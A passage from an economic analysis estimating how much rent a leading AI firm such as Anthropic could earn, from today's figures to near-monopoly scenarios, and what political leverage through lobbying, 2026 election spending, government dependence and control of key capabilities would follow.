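| $200 billion | $117 billion | $60 billion | $23 billion | 12% |
| $150 billion | $117 billion | $45 billion | −$12 billion | −8% |

Revenue of $167 billion would only cover costs, before any return on capital. The middle row shows what Anthropic reportedly expected for 2028. If revenue fell a quarter below that level, the profit would become a loss. The same would happen in a price war if customers used as much computing as before but paid a quarter less. In practice the swing from profit to loss would be larger, because salaries do not fall with sales.

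Anthropic could recover some of the money by renting out computers it did not need. But it would most likely have spare capacity when demand for AI had fallen short everywhere, and rents for computers would then be low. The computers could also lose their value quickly. Martens cites a 2024 estimate that better chips make old ones worthless within 8.5 months. That looks too short, since AI firms were paying extra for almost any available compute in 2026, but five-year leases still leave Anthropic at risk of paying for outdated machines.

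The suppliers would keep collecting their rent until the AI firm could no longer pay. With the money from its listing, Anthropic has over $210 billion, enough to cover nearly two years of those payments without any revenue. Some suppliers have taken on part of the risk. According to Dina, Broadcom is backstopping a $63 billion chip deal by promising to pay if the party that owes the money doesn't.

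Long commitments can still be the right choice. A firm that waits until demand is certain must either pay the short-term price, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, or turn customers away. Committing early raises *m* if the forecast is right and lowers it if the forecast is wrong, so it widens the range of possible rents.

### A range for *m*

For a leading AI firm that has stopped growing rapidly, a reasonable central estimate is that rent would be 15% of revenue. Running the models might take 20% of revenue, a little more than today because of price cuts. Training might take 25%, well below today's 40%, and staff, partners and everything else 30%. That leaves 25%, and subtracting 5 points for corporate tax and about 5 for a normal return on capital gives 15%. By comparison, Apple's rent is about 24% of its revenue.

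If rivals keep up, each firm has to spend whatever it earns on the next model, and *m* is close to zero. A firm whose rivals had fallen far behind could cut its training budget without losing customers, and its *m* might reach 40%. Nvidia's figure of about half shows that such margins are possible at very large scale, though it has kept them for only a few years. The weakest part of the central estimate is the assumption that training's share of revenue falls. If that share stayed at 40%, the same calculation would put *m* at about 3%.

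## Putting the factors together, from today to the extreme case

On the central estimates, the leading AI firm gets 30% of AI spending and keeps 15% of its revenue as rent, so its rent is 4.5% of AI spending. For that rent to reach 1% of GDP, AI spending would have to be 22% of GDP, a larger share than the United States spends on health care. The table shows five cases, from Anthropic today to a near-monopoly over half of American work. GDP stays at today's level, $33 trillion for the United States and $120 trillion for the world.

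| Case | AI spending (*A*) | Firm's share (*s*) | Firm's revenue | Rent margin (*m*) | Rent a year | Rent / US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic now | $200 billion (0.17% of world GDP) | 34% | $68 billion | 0–7% | $0–5 billion | 0–0.014% |
| $200 billion firm | $670 billion (0.6% of world GDP) | 30% | $200 billion | 20% | $40 billion | 0.12% |
| Amodei's firm | $12 trillion (10% of world GDP) | 25% | $3 trillion | 30% | $900 billion | 2.7% |
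| Half of US work, low price | $2 trillion (6% of US GDP) | 50% | $1 trillion | 50% | $500 billion | 1.5% |
| Half of US work, high price | $5.9 trillion (18% of US GDP) | 80% | $4.8 trillion | 80% | $3.8 trillion | 11.5% |

The $200 billion firm is the AI firm from the first worked example, and its revenue is about what Anthropic reportedly expects in 2028.

Amodei's firm sells AI labour at a fifth of what people cost. At a 30% margin, its rent would equal a fifth of what all US corporations earn today. As a share of US GDP, it would be six times the largest profit of any of the eight American giants. The rent would be only 0.75% of world GDP, which is the fairer comparison for a firm with most of its customers abroad.

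The last two cases cover only the United States, where paid work costs about 60% of GDP, counting benefits and the work of the self-employed. Half of that work costs 30% of GDP. If AI does it for a fifth of the old cost, the firm's rent is

0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 1.5% of GDP

If AI does the same work for 60% of the old cost and one firm has an 80% share and an 80% margin, the rent is

0.30 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 11.5% of GDP

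Aramco's profit in 2024 was 8.4% of Saudi GDP. Employees' pay alone is about 42% of US GDP, and using that figure would lower both results by about 30%.

In both cases, workers lose pay equal to 30% of GDP unless they find other jobs, but the AI firm's rent is only part of that amount. At the low price, buyers of AI save 24 of the 30 points, the firm's rent is 1.5 points, and the other 4.5 go to its costs and competitors. At the high price, buyers save only 12 points and the firm's rent is 11.5.

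### Which input matters most

The next table starts from AI spending of 2% of GDP, a 30% share and a 15% margin, which give rent of 0.09% of GDP. It then changes one input at a time, across the range the evidence so far supports.

| Input | Low value | Rent / GDP | High value | Rent / GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spending | 0.2% of GDP | 0.009% | 10% of GDP | 0.45% |
| Firm's share | 10% | 0.03% | 70% | 0.21% |
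| Rent margin | 3% | 0.018% | 40% | 0.24% |

Rent varies most with AI spending, by a factor of 50 across its range, compared with 13 for the margin and 7 for the share. No input by itself raises rent above 0.45% of GDP, which is about what the most profitable American giant earns as a share of GDP. With all three inputs at their high values, rent is 2.8% of GDP. The 11.5% case requires every input to be well above its range.

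The price of AI matters more than the table suggests because it affects two of the inputs. In the low-price case, work that used to cost $100 sells for $20, and a 50% margin means that it costs the firm $10, including a normal return on capital. If the firm charged $60 with the same technology and costs, its margin would rise to 83%. It could charge $60 only if customers had no good alternative, in which case it would also have a very large share of the market. Most of the difference between 1.5% and 11.5% therefore comes from assuming that no strong competitor is left.

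### From rent to a founder's fortune

If investors require an 8% return and expect rent to grow by 5% a year, the $900 billion that Amodei's firm collects is worth $30 trillion. That is the market value Amodei gives, so his figures are consistent with a rent margin of about 30%. It is also nearly two-fifths of what the whole US stock market was worth in mid-2026. (The calculation treats the rent as after tax and leaves out the capital investors have put in, which would add something.)

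A founder with 1.8% of the firm would have a stake worth $540 billion, or 1.6% of US GDP, which is between Carnegie's and Rockefeller's fortunes as shares of GDP. A founder with 48% would have a stake worth $14 trillion, or 44% of GDP. That is about 16 times the share for Musk's fortune in early December 2026, which was just over $900 billion, or about 2.7% of GDP.

If investors expected no growth in rent, the firm would be worth $11 trillion, and the two stakes would be worth $200 billion and $5.4 trillion. So even a large change in expected growth matters much less than the size of the founder's stake.

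Rapid economic growth could also lower the firm's value. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save, so investors would demand a higher return. If the gap between the required return and the growth rate of rent widened from 3 percentage points to 6, the firm would be worth half as much with the same current rent.

### If AI makes the economy larger

A fixed GDP is realistic only if the people AI replaces do no other paid work. If they all found equally productive jobs, GDP could be up to 30% larger, and the two results for US work would fall to about 1.2% and 9%.

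*The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, lists estimates of how much AI will raise GDP. Its ten-year estimates for the United States range from about 1%, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 20–45%, in a paper from the Bank for International Settlements. For comparison, the chapter puts the gain from earlier information technology at about 14%.

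The White House suggests that recent data seem to rule out the lowest estimates of how much AI will raise productivity, because AI investment raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. But building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI in it turns out to be useful. Economists also disagree about how much the investment added. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* puts it at 0.4 percentage points of growth in 2025, while economists at Goldman Sachs argued that imports of equipment cancelled it out.

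Even a 45% gain in GDP would only reduce a rent of 1.5% of GDP to 1.0%. Growth is much faster in models where AI can do everything people do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate an economy where AI takes over every task within 20 years. Wages rise a little, then collapse before automation is complete, and output eventually grows by 18% a year. After ten years at that rate, GDP would be five times as large. If the rent of Amodei's firm stayed at $900 billion, it would fall from 2.7% of GDP to 0.5%. To keep its share of GDP, the firm would need spending on AI to grow as fast as the rest of the economy.

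### Why a cheap sector can shrink

Two centuries ago, most workers were farmers. Machines have since taken over nearly all of that work, but the machines' owners did not end up with most of the economy's income. Morningstar attributes this to a collapse in the price of food relative to other goods. In 1967, the economist William Baumol described the general pattern, in which sectors where productivity rises quickly often shrink as a share of GDP and spending moves to work that is hard to speed up.

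Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply Baumol's idea to automation. In their model, the economy needs many different tasks, and more of one is a poor substitute for another. People do some of the tasks and machines do the rest. If *β* is the fraction of tasks that machines do, *K* the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour, then

capital's share of income / labour's share = (*β*/(1 − *β*))^(1 − *ρ*) × (*K*/*L*)^*ρ*

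Here *ρ* is negative because the tasks are poor substitutes. Automating more tasks raises the first term and therefore capital's share. Building more machines lowers the second term, because what machines make becomes cheaper. If *ρ* is −1, raising the automated share of tasks from 50% to 90% multiplies the first term by 81, so capital per worker would have to rise 81-fold to offset it. In one simulation where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, capital's share of income levels off at about a third and workers keep the rest, even though they do a shrinking share of the tasks.

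How much buyers spend on a cheaper kind of work depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily they use more of it in place of other things. Suppose AI takes over work that makes up 30% of GDP, and its price falls to a fraction *p* of the human price. AI's share of GDP is then

0.3*p*^(1 − σ) / (0.3*p*^(1 − σ) + 0.7)

| Price of AI relative to people | AI's share of GDP if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 1.5 |
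|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 16% | 30% | 49% |
| 2% | 6% | 30% | 75% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 30% | 91% |

The worked cases assumed that customers buy the same amount of work at any price. With σ at 0.5, they buy more as the price falls, so at a fifth of the human price AI spending is 16% of GDP instead of 6%. A firm with a 50% share and a 50% margin then earns rent of 4% of GDP instead of 1.5%. If competition pushes the price down to 0.2% of the human price, the firm's rent at the same share and margin is 0.5% of GDP.

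AI's output seems to be growing much faster than spending on it. According to the newsletter Import AI, a paper by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada finds that the American AI economy is growing at about 2,000% a year, yet hardly shows up in GDP statistics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew roughly fourfold in 2025. Rapidly falling prices would explain at least part of the gap.

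Baumol's effect shrinks the AI sector only if the price of AI falls, and a monopolist would keep the price high. When σ is below 1, a higher price brings in more revenue, so a firm without competitors would charge almost as much as human workers cost. Baumol's effect therefore does little to limit a monopoly. It mainly limits the size of a competitive AI industry, in which no firm would earn much rent anyway.

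### How long the weak links last

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the tasks that machines cannot yet do "weak links", because they hold back the economy however good machines become at everything else. If AI provided unlimited free output in tasks that make up 30% of GDP, and σ were 0.5, GDP would rise by only 43% if the replaced workers stayed idle, but would roughly double if they all moved to the remaining tasks.

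Jones and Tonetti measured past automation and used the results to simulate future growth. They estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) between 1950 and 2023 if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth speeds up but only reaches 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060. Their figures are preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to identify which tasks had been automated.

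Writing alone, Jones similarly concludes that AI's effect on growth will be modest for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take these bottlenecks.

Amodei gives a reason to expect the weak links to disappear faster than before. If a machine makes widgets but cannot load its own raw material, people can load it and make far more widgets. With earlier machines, such gaps lasted for decades. AI firms collect examples of the tasks each model fails at and train the next model on them, and Amodei says they often close a gap within months. This argument is good for tasks done on a computer but weaker for tasks that need a body, a licence or somebody's trust,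 where more training data may not help.

### When machines can do all the work

If no weak links are left, Baumol's effect stops protecting workers' share of income. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that some finite amount of compute can do any job and that compute keeps growing. AI then takes over all the work that growth depends on, output grows in line with compute, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero. Wages do not fall towards zero, because workers still earn the value of the compute needed to replace them, and total wages are higher than in an economy without AI.

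By Restrepo's figures, this could take decades. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, or about 10^26 to 10^28 for 8 billion people. The world's computers performed about 10^21 a second in 2023, a thousand times more than in 2007. At that pace they would match human brains between 2050 and 2060, when labour's share would be at most half. It could happen sooner, because software often needs much less computation than a brain for the same job.

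Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, doubt that compute will keep growing so fast. The performance of ordinary processors improved by 52% a year around 2000 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, makes a similar argument about wealth. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so in the past each unit of capital earned less as its owners accumulated more. Robots that need no workers would stay useful however many there were, and capital's share of income would rise towards 100%. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, by Albrecht, points out that most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour well below the level this requires. Trammell accepts those estimates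 for the past, but they are weak evidence about machines that can do everything a worker can.

The dispute is over whether some essential task will always need a person. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if even one essential physical task does need a person, labour can keep a constant share of income no matter how much compute there is. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that AI lowers labour's share only if it is a close enough substitute for labour (an elasticity of substitution, σ, above 1), and that wages can rise even as that share falls.

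A fall in labour's share would not necessarily make any AI firm richer. Restrepo assumes perfect competition, so the income labour loses goes to everyone who owns compute, as a return on what they paid for it. Korinek and Suh find that compute can earn very high returns after a sudden advance in AI, until investors build enough of it that it earns the same as any other capital. This adjustment may take a long time, but afterwards none of the income is rent.

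Lasting rent would go to the owner of something others cannot reproduce. Korinek and Suh also model an economy that depends on a fixed supply of minerals, whose owners receive 10% of output forever. An AI firm would be in that position only if its models stayed as hard to copy as a mineral deposit. Capital could therefore end up with almost all of the economy's income while the leading AI firm's rent stayed below 1% of GDP.

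### Using the AI instead of selling it

An AI firm could keep its best model to itself and compete with its customers, as an insurer, a drug maker or a law firm. The formula for rent does not count this income, because the firm's customers would be paying for insurance or medicine. It needs an extra term for each industry the firm enters:

(industry's sales/GDP) × (firm's share of the industry) × (rent margin there)

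This has already begun in software. The programming tool Cursor runs on models from firms that also sell their own coding agents.

Suppose an industry has sales of $500 billion a year and no rent, and half of its costs pay for work that AI could do. If the AI firm sells its model to the industry's companies for a fifth of what that work used to cost, it receives $50 billion a year. Running the model costs $25 billion, so the firm's rent is $25 billion.

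If the AI firm enters the industry instead, it spends $25 billion on AI and $250 billion on everything else, for a total of $275 billion. Competitors that still rely on people have costs of $500 billion. By charging slightly less than they do, the AI firm could take the whole market and earn rent of almost $225 billion, nine times what it would earn by selling the model.

But if the competitors can buy an equally good model elsewhere for $50 billion, their costs fall to $300 billion, and so does the price of the industry's output. The AI firm then earns at most $25 billion, the same as before. Entering other industries is therefore much more profitable than selling the model, but only when no other firm has a comparable one.

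A monopolist could collect most of the $225 billion by selling AI for almost as much as the workers cost. It might still prefer to enter its customers' industries and keep the model to itself, because rivals could not train on the model's outputs and it would not have to bargain with every customer. In the most extreme version, the firm's own businesses do 80% of the replaced American work and sell the results at the old prices. With the same running costs as in the 11.5% case, its rent would be 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.88, or about 21% of GDP.

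Many things would stop a firm from getting near that figure, including the amount of capital it would need. Walmart has about 21 cents invested for every dollar of yearly sales. At that ratio, businesses with sales of 10% of US GDP would need about $700 billion, more than three times the cash Anthropic has, and businesses that run factories or power plants would need much more. An AI firm with very expensive shares could use them to buy existing companies, as SpaceX is doing with Cursor. But the sellers would want to be paid for the profits they already expect, so the buyer would gain only from what its AI added.

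Running a business also takes knowledge that is not in the model. Korinek and Suh argue that the processes a company develops for using new technology are a form of capital that is specific to its task and takes time to build up. The AI firm would also need licences, suppliers and customers who trust it, and would have to acquire these separately in each industry.

Compute that an AI firm used for its own businesses could not serve paying customers, so each new business would have to earn more per chip than selling AI does. Customers would also have a reason to leave a supplier that might compete with them, and a firm with compute commitments as large as Anthropic's could not afford to lose many customers.

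Startups may take over the slow industries first. Amodei expects that if large companies are slow to adopt AI, startups that need far fewer workers will replace them. These startups would buy AI from whichever supplier offered the best terms. If there were several good suppliers, most of the gain would go to the startups and then, as they competed with each other, to their customers.

Entering another industry would be most valuable to a firm with a short lead, if it could use that lead to acquire something lasting. A drug patent runs for 20 years, so a firm that was ahead for only six months could patent discoveries that paid off long after its rivals had caught up. It could also buy mineral rights or sites with good power connections before others saw how valuable they would become. But each patent covers a single invention, and a new drug must still go through years of trials, during which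 rivals could patent their own discoveries.

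## What political leverage follows at each scale

The AI firm in the first worked example collects rent of $40 billion a year, enough to pay for three two-year cycles of federal election campaigns in the United States. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, put campaign spending in the 2000 elections at 0.04% of national income. The same share of today's GDP is about $13 billion. A year of Apple's rent would pay for seven such cycles, but no firm has spent anything close to that.

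A firm has political leverage when it can get things from a government that it would not otherwise get. It can gain leverage by spending money on lobbying, campaigns and media ownership. Even quite small firms can afford this, but the effect seems to level off as spending rises. A firm also has leverage when a government would damage its own economy, tax revenue or voters' pensions by damaging the firm, and this dependence grows roughly in line with the firm's size. Finally, a firm can control a capability that a government needs, such as a communications network or an AI model that no rival can match. This kind of leverage depends on how good the best alternative is, so even a firm with modest revenue can have it.

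### Does market power turn into political power?

Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, argues that market power gives firms both the ability and the need to gain political power. Money buys political power, which then makes more money, a cycle he calls the "Medici vicious circle" after the bankers who came to rule Florence. According to ProMarket, the blog of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, a firm in a competitive market has little reason to seek political power, because it would pay the full cost of winning a favourable rule but share the benefit with its competitors. It also has no excess profit to spend.

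According to a CFA Institute digest (2018), the strength of the circle depends on six conditions outside the market, including the state of the media, the independence of prosecutors and judges, and campaign finance laws. AIER, a free-market research institute, objects that Zingales overlooks the opposite danger, that a government takes effective control of companies without owning them.

Market power can reinforce itself through politics only if it leads firms to spend more on politics and that spending changes policy. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, tested whether market power raises political spending. In their Cournot model, *R* represents favourable regulation, such as a tariff on a foreign rival. The price is *A* + *R* − *Q*, where *A* is the size of the market and *Q* is total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. Let *X* = *A* + *R* − 1.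 Two competing firms then earn *X*²/9 each, and a single merged firm earns *X*²/4. A small increase in *R* raises the competitors' combined profit by 4*X*/9 per unit of *R* and the merged firm's profit by *X*/2, which is one-eighth more. The competitors gain less because each responds to the higher price by producing more, which pushes the price back down.

Cowgill and colleagues matched American companies' mergers between 1999 and 2017 with their federal lobbying and campaign contributions. They combined the merging firms' spending before the merger as well as after it, so that adding two budgets together would not look like an increase. In one test, they compared each combined firm's spending before and after its merger. In the other, they used economy-wide merger waves, which affect some firms more than others for reasons unrelated to their lobbying plans.

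In both tests, lobbying rose by $70,000 to $180,000 (15–35%) per half-year after the average merger. The increase was larger when the firms were bigger or in the same industry. Campaign contributions rose by only $4,000 to $10,000, and this increase was not statistically significant in every version of the test. An earlier study by McCarty and Shahshahani, which Cowgill and colleagues cite, found no strong link between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is. The merger study is better evidence of cause and effect because it follows the same firms through a sudden change, but it measures what firms spend, not what they get for it.

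### What political money buys

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics, given what governments hand out. Ansolabehere and colleagues found the same puzzle in 2000. Defence contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties that year, when the government bought about $134 billion of equipment and services from the industry. One study of the sugar industry implied that $192,000 in contributions had protected subsidies worth more than $5 billion over five years. If such returns were generally available, far more firms would contribute, yet 40% of the 500 largest companies did not even have a political action committee (PAC), the fund companies must use to give to candidates.

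Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that campaign contributions usually buy very little. They surveyed nearly 40 studies of whether contributions change how members of Congress vote, and in about three-quarters of the results the effect was statistically insignificant or the opposite of what donors wanted. They also studied the House of Representatives from 1978 to 1994, using the US Chamber of Commerce's score of how often each member voted with business, from 0 to 100. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a score at most 2 points higher, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised it by more than 30. The 2-point difference disappeared when they compared each member only with the same member in other years. Companies give to politicians who already agree with them, which makes contributions look more effective than they are.

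"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" suggests that most donors give for the same reasons that people give to charity. In 2000 about 21 million Americans gave an average of $115 each, so politicians could raise money without depending on companies.

That reassurance is weaker now that companies can spend without limit on independent campaigning and billionaires make a large part of federal contributions. The test also covers only recorded votes, and a company may care more about a clause in a committee draft or a bill that never reaches a vote. In 1997–98 interest groups spent about ten times as much on lobbying as on PAC contributions, which suggests that they valued access to lawmakers more than helping them win elections.

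Political spending probably has the most influence on questions that few voters notice. Almost nobody chooses a member of Congress because of sugar prices. An AI firm that takes a few percent of GDP could not stay that obscure, so each dollar it spends on politics might buy less influence than a dollar from a much smaller company.

### The test of 2026

OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as much as before, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly three times as much, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years. Anthropic's spending was 0.02% of its revenue. At that rate, Amodei's firm, with $3 trillion in revenue, would spend about $650 million a year on lobbying,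 roughly a seventh of what all companies and groups now spend in Washington.

Lobbying does not grow in proportion to revenue, though. Anthropic spent more than half as much on lobbying as Google, with less than a tenth of the revenue of Google's parent company. It also overtook Nvidia in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology firm.

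Most AI political money went into elections. AI developers and a few rich individuals gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. These super PACs spent $72.3 million according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), or $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

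The AI industry was on both sides of the debate over regulation. Gage attributes $27.9 million to groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million to groups that want more.

| Group | Main donors | Aim | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost three competitive races; won safe seats and one closer race |
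| Public First | Anthropic, its staff and its chief executive | Stronger safeguards | Its Democrats won; all but one of its Republicans in close races lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, according to Gage. Sledge (2026) adds in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections.

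Leading the Future's largest bet in a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where its groups and an allied group that promotes data centres spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. Leading the Future started with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

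Most of these results reflect the national swing to the Democrats, who gained more than 40 House seats. Public First shows this best, because it ran one message through a single network, and the Democrats it backed won while most of its Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district it spent $857,426 on the Republican, while Leading the Future spent $259,574 on the Democrat, who won. The swing may also explain the perfect record of the groups that attacked AI money. Gage counts eleven targets, but that includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans.

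June's Democratic primary in New York's 12th district is a cleaner test of the industry's political spending because party loyalties could not decide it. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores finished second despite Public First's larger spending. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so although the industry's money may have helped defeat a critic, it did not elect an ally.

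Super PACs often claim high success rates. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future, supported winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million supported losing candidates. Crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, but he won. Fairshake had taken credit when Brown lost his seat in 2024. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a first count of crypto and AI money together, with $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

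A large fund can influence politicians without spending anything if they fear it will pay for their opponents' advertisements. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to fear the industry's groups less after those groups' defeats, and thinks a strong AI law has become much more likely. The industry would then lose leverage, though one good election could restore it.

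Voters also sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In one poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more people named other issues, such as the cost of living.

Owning media may have a more lasting effect than campaign advertising. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared American towns where cable carried the conservative channel by 2000 with similar towns where it did not, and found that the channel raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. An effect of that size decides only very close elections, but it continues after the campaign. An AI firm with rent of $40 billion a year could buy a company at the price Musk paid for Twitter with little more than one year's rent. It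 may not need to, because people already ask its assistant about politics. The firm's influence through the assistant would depend on how many people use and trust it. Researchers could look for slanted answers by putting the same questions to several firms' models, so a firm would find it hard to hide a strong bias while good rivals existed.

### When a government depends on a firm

The next table compares how much three of the firms from the earlier estimates could spend with how much the US government would depend on them. It assumes that Americans own all the shares and spend 3 cents less a year for every dollar of share value they lose, a common rule of thumb, and that the firm pays 21% federal tax on all its profits. These assumptions probably overstate the dependence.

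| Firm | Federal election cycles that a year's rent would pay for | Fall in US spending if its shares lost a third of their value | Tax on its rent as a share of federal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic now | Less than half of one | 0.03% of GDP | Almost none |
| $200 billion firm | 3 | 0.04% of GDP | 0.2% |
| Amodei's firm | About 70 | 0.9% of GDP | About 3.5% |

The $200 billion firm could outspend every candidate in the country, but its failure would barely affect the economy. A fall in the share price of Amodei's firm could cause a recession by itself. That firm would be worth $30 trillion, so if it joined today's stock market, it would make up more than a quarter of a pension fund that held every American share in proportion to its value. Politicians would have a strong reason to protect its share price even if it gave them no money.

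The AI industry as a whole is already close to that size. The five largest American companies made up roughly 27% of the stock market in mid-2026, and all of them except Apple invest heavily in AI or supply the industry. Yet Nvidia lost about $1.5 trillion of market value between early October and early December, enough to reduce spending by 0.14% of GDP by the same rule of thumb, and senators of both parties were still publicly attacking its chief executive.

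How much US economic growth depends on AI investment is harder to establish. Investment adds to growth only when it rises. If companies spent the same amount on data centres next year as this year, the spending would still support jobs but add nothing to growth. By the White House estimate, AI investment accounted for most of the growth in the first half of 2025. Morningstar's estimate is about a fifth of the whole year's growth, and the Goldman Sachs economists' is almost none.

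Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs has warned that short-term bans on new data centres could affect about 45% of the capacity that companies plan to add in the United States. Morningstar estimates that losing that much investment would reduce economic growth by roughly 0.2 percentage points. Many voters seem willing to accept slower growth, partly because its benefits are spread across the country while the noise and higher electricity bills affect people who live near the data centres.

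No single AI firm accounts for most of the investment. Anthropic's payments due to suppliers in the year to September 2027 equal 0.2% of GDP. But a firm can threaten to build in another state or country, as Nokia reportedly did in Finland, and governments that compete for investment may give way even when the sums are small. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the importance of data centres to growth already ties technology companies' interests to the government's, making the companies reluctant to criticise the government and the government reluctant to regulate them.

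Tax dependence could become the firm's strongest form of leverage. Taxes on individuals' income and payrolls supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. In an extreme case where one firm does most of the work that half of American workers used to do, and charges a high price for it, much of that revenue would disappear. If half of it did, tax on the firm's $3.8 trillion of rent would supply about a fifth of the remaining federal revenue. Taxing what customers save by using the firm would reduce that share. Parliament rescued the East India Company in 1773 partly to protect the customs duties on its imports, and a government in this position would have a far stronger reason to keep its largest taxpayer healthy.

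### Controlling something governments need

This kind of leverage is as large as the loss the government would suffer by using the next-best supplier. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend SpaceX's Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. SpaceX's revenue that year was less than 0.02% of US GDP, but no other company could provide a comparable service, so Musk could affect the course of a war.

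An AI firm would have similar influence if its models were the only ones that could find the weaknesses in a country's computer networks, or plan military operations much faster than an enemy could. If there were several good suppliers, the government could switch. If the leader were six months ahead, switching would set the government back six months, which matters little for processing tax forms but perhaps a great deal in a cyberattack. The leader's market share is therefore a poor measure of its leverage. A firm that kept its best model to itself would earn little revenue from it but might have more leverage than a firm that sold its model to everyone.

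Being indispensable can also make a firm a target. The Defense Department relied on AT&T, but the Justice Department still broke the company up. An American AI firm needs American electricity, land and permission to export, so it can put pressure on a foreign government more easily than on its own.

### If governments no longer need citizens' work

Money, dependence and capability all measure how much stronger a firm becomes. Amodei also argues briefly that citizens would become weaker at the same time, which could matter even if no single firm collected much rent. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

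The argument starts from the claim that governments respond to their people partly because they need them. Workers pay most of the taxes and can stop the economy by striking. Governments also need people to serve as soldiers, police and officials, and some of them will refuse orders they find outrageous.

This scenario assumes that AI and robots could do nearly all work more cheaply than people. A government could then fund itself by taxing AI profits, as Saudi Arabia's government funds itself largely from oil. The timing is uncertain. Restrepo's figures suggest that computers might not match the combined computing power of the world's brains until the 2050s, and physical work could take longer to automate than office work.

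The argument depends most on the claim that rights and elections would not protect people for long without this bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and governments to replace people one decision at a time, because those that refuse fall behind. They do not assume that anyone plans to seize power or that an AI system turns against people. Owners of AI can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, and the new laws then make it easier to replace more people. If this continues long enough, people could lose the influence they would need to reverse it.

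Retired Americans are the best reason to doubt that step. They do little paid work and could not call an effective strike, yet Social Security and Medicare, the pension and health programmes that mainly serve them, take about a third of the federal budget. They have influence because they vote in large numbers and officials count the votes honestly. Voters also beat the AI industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures in 2026 without withholding any work.

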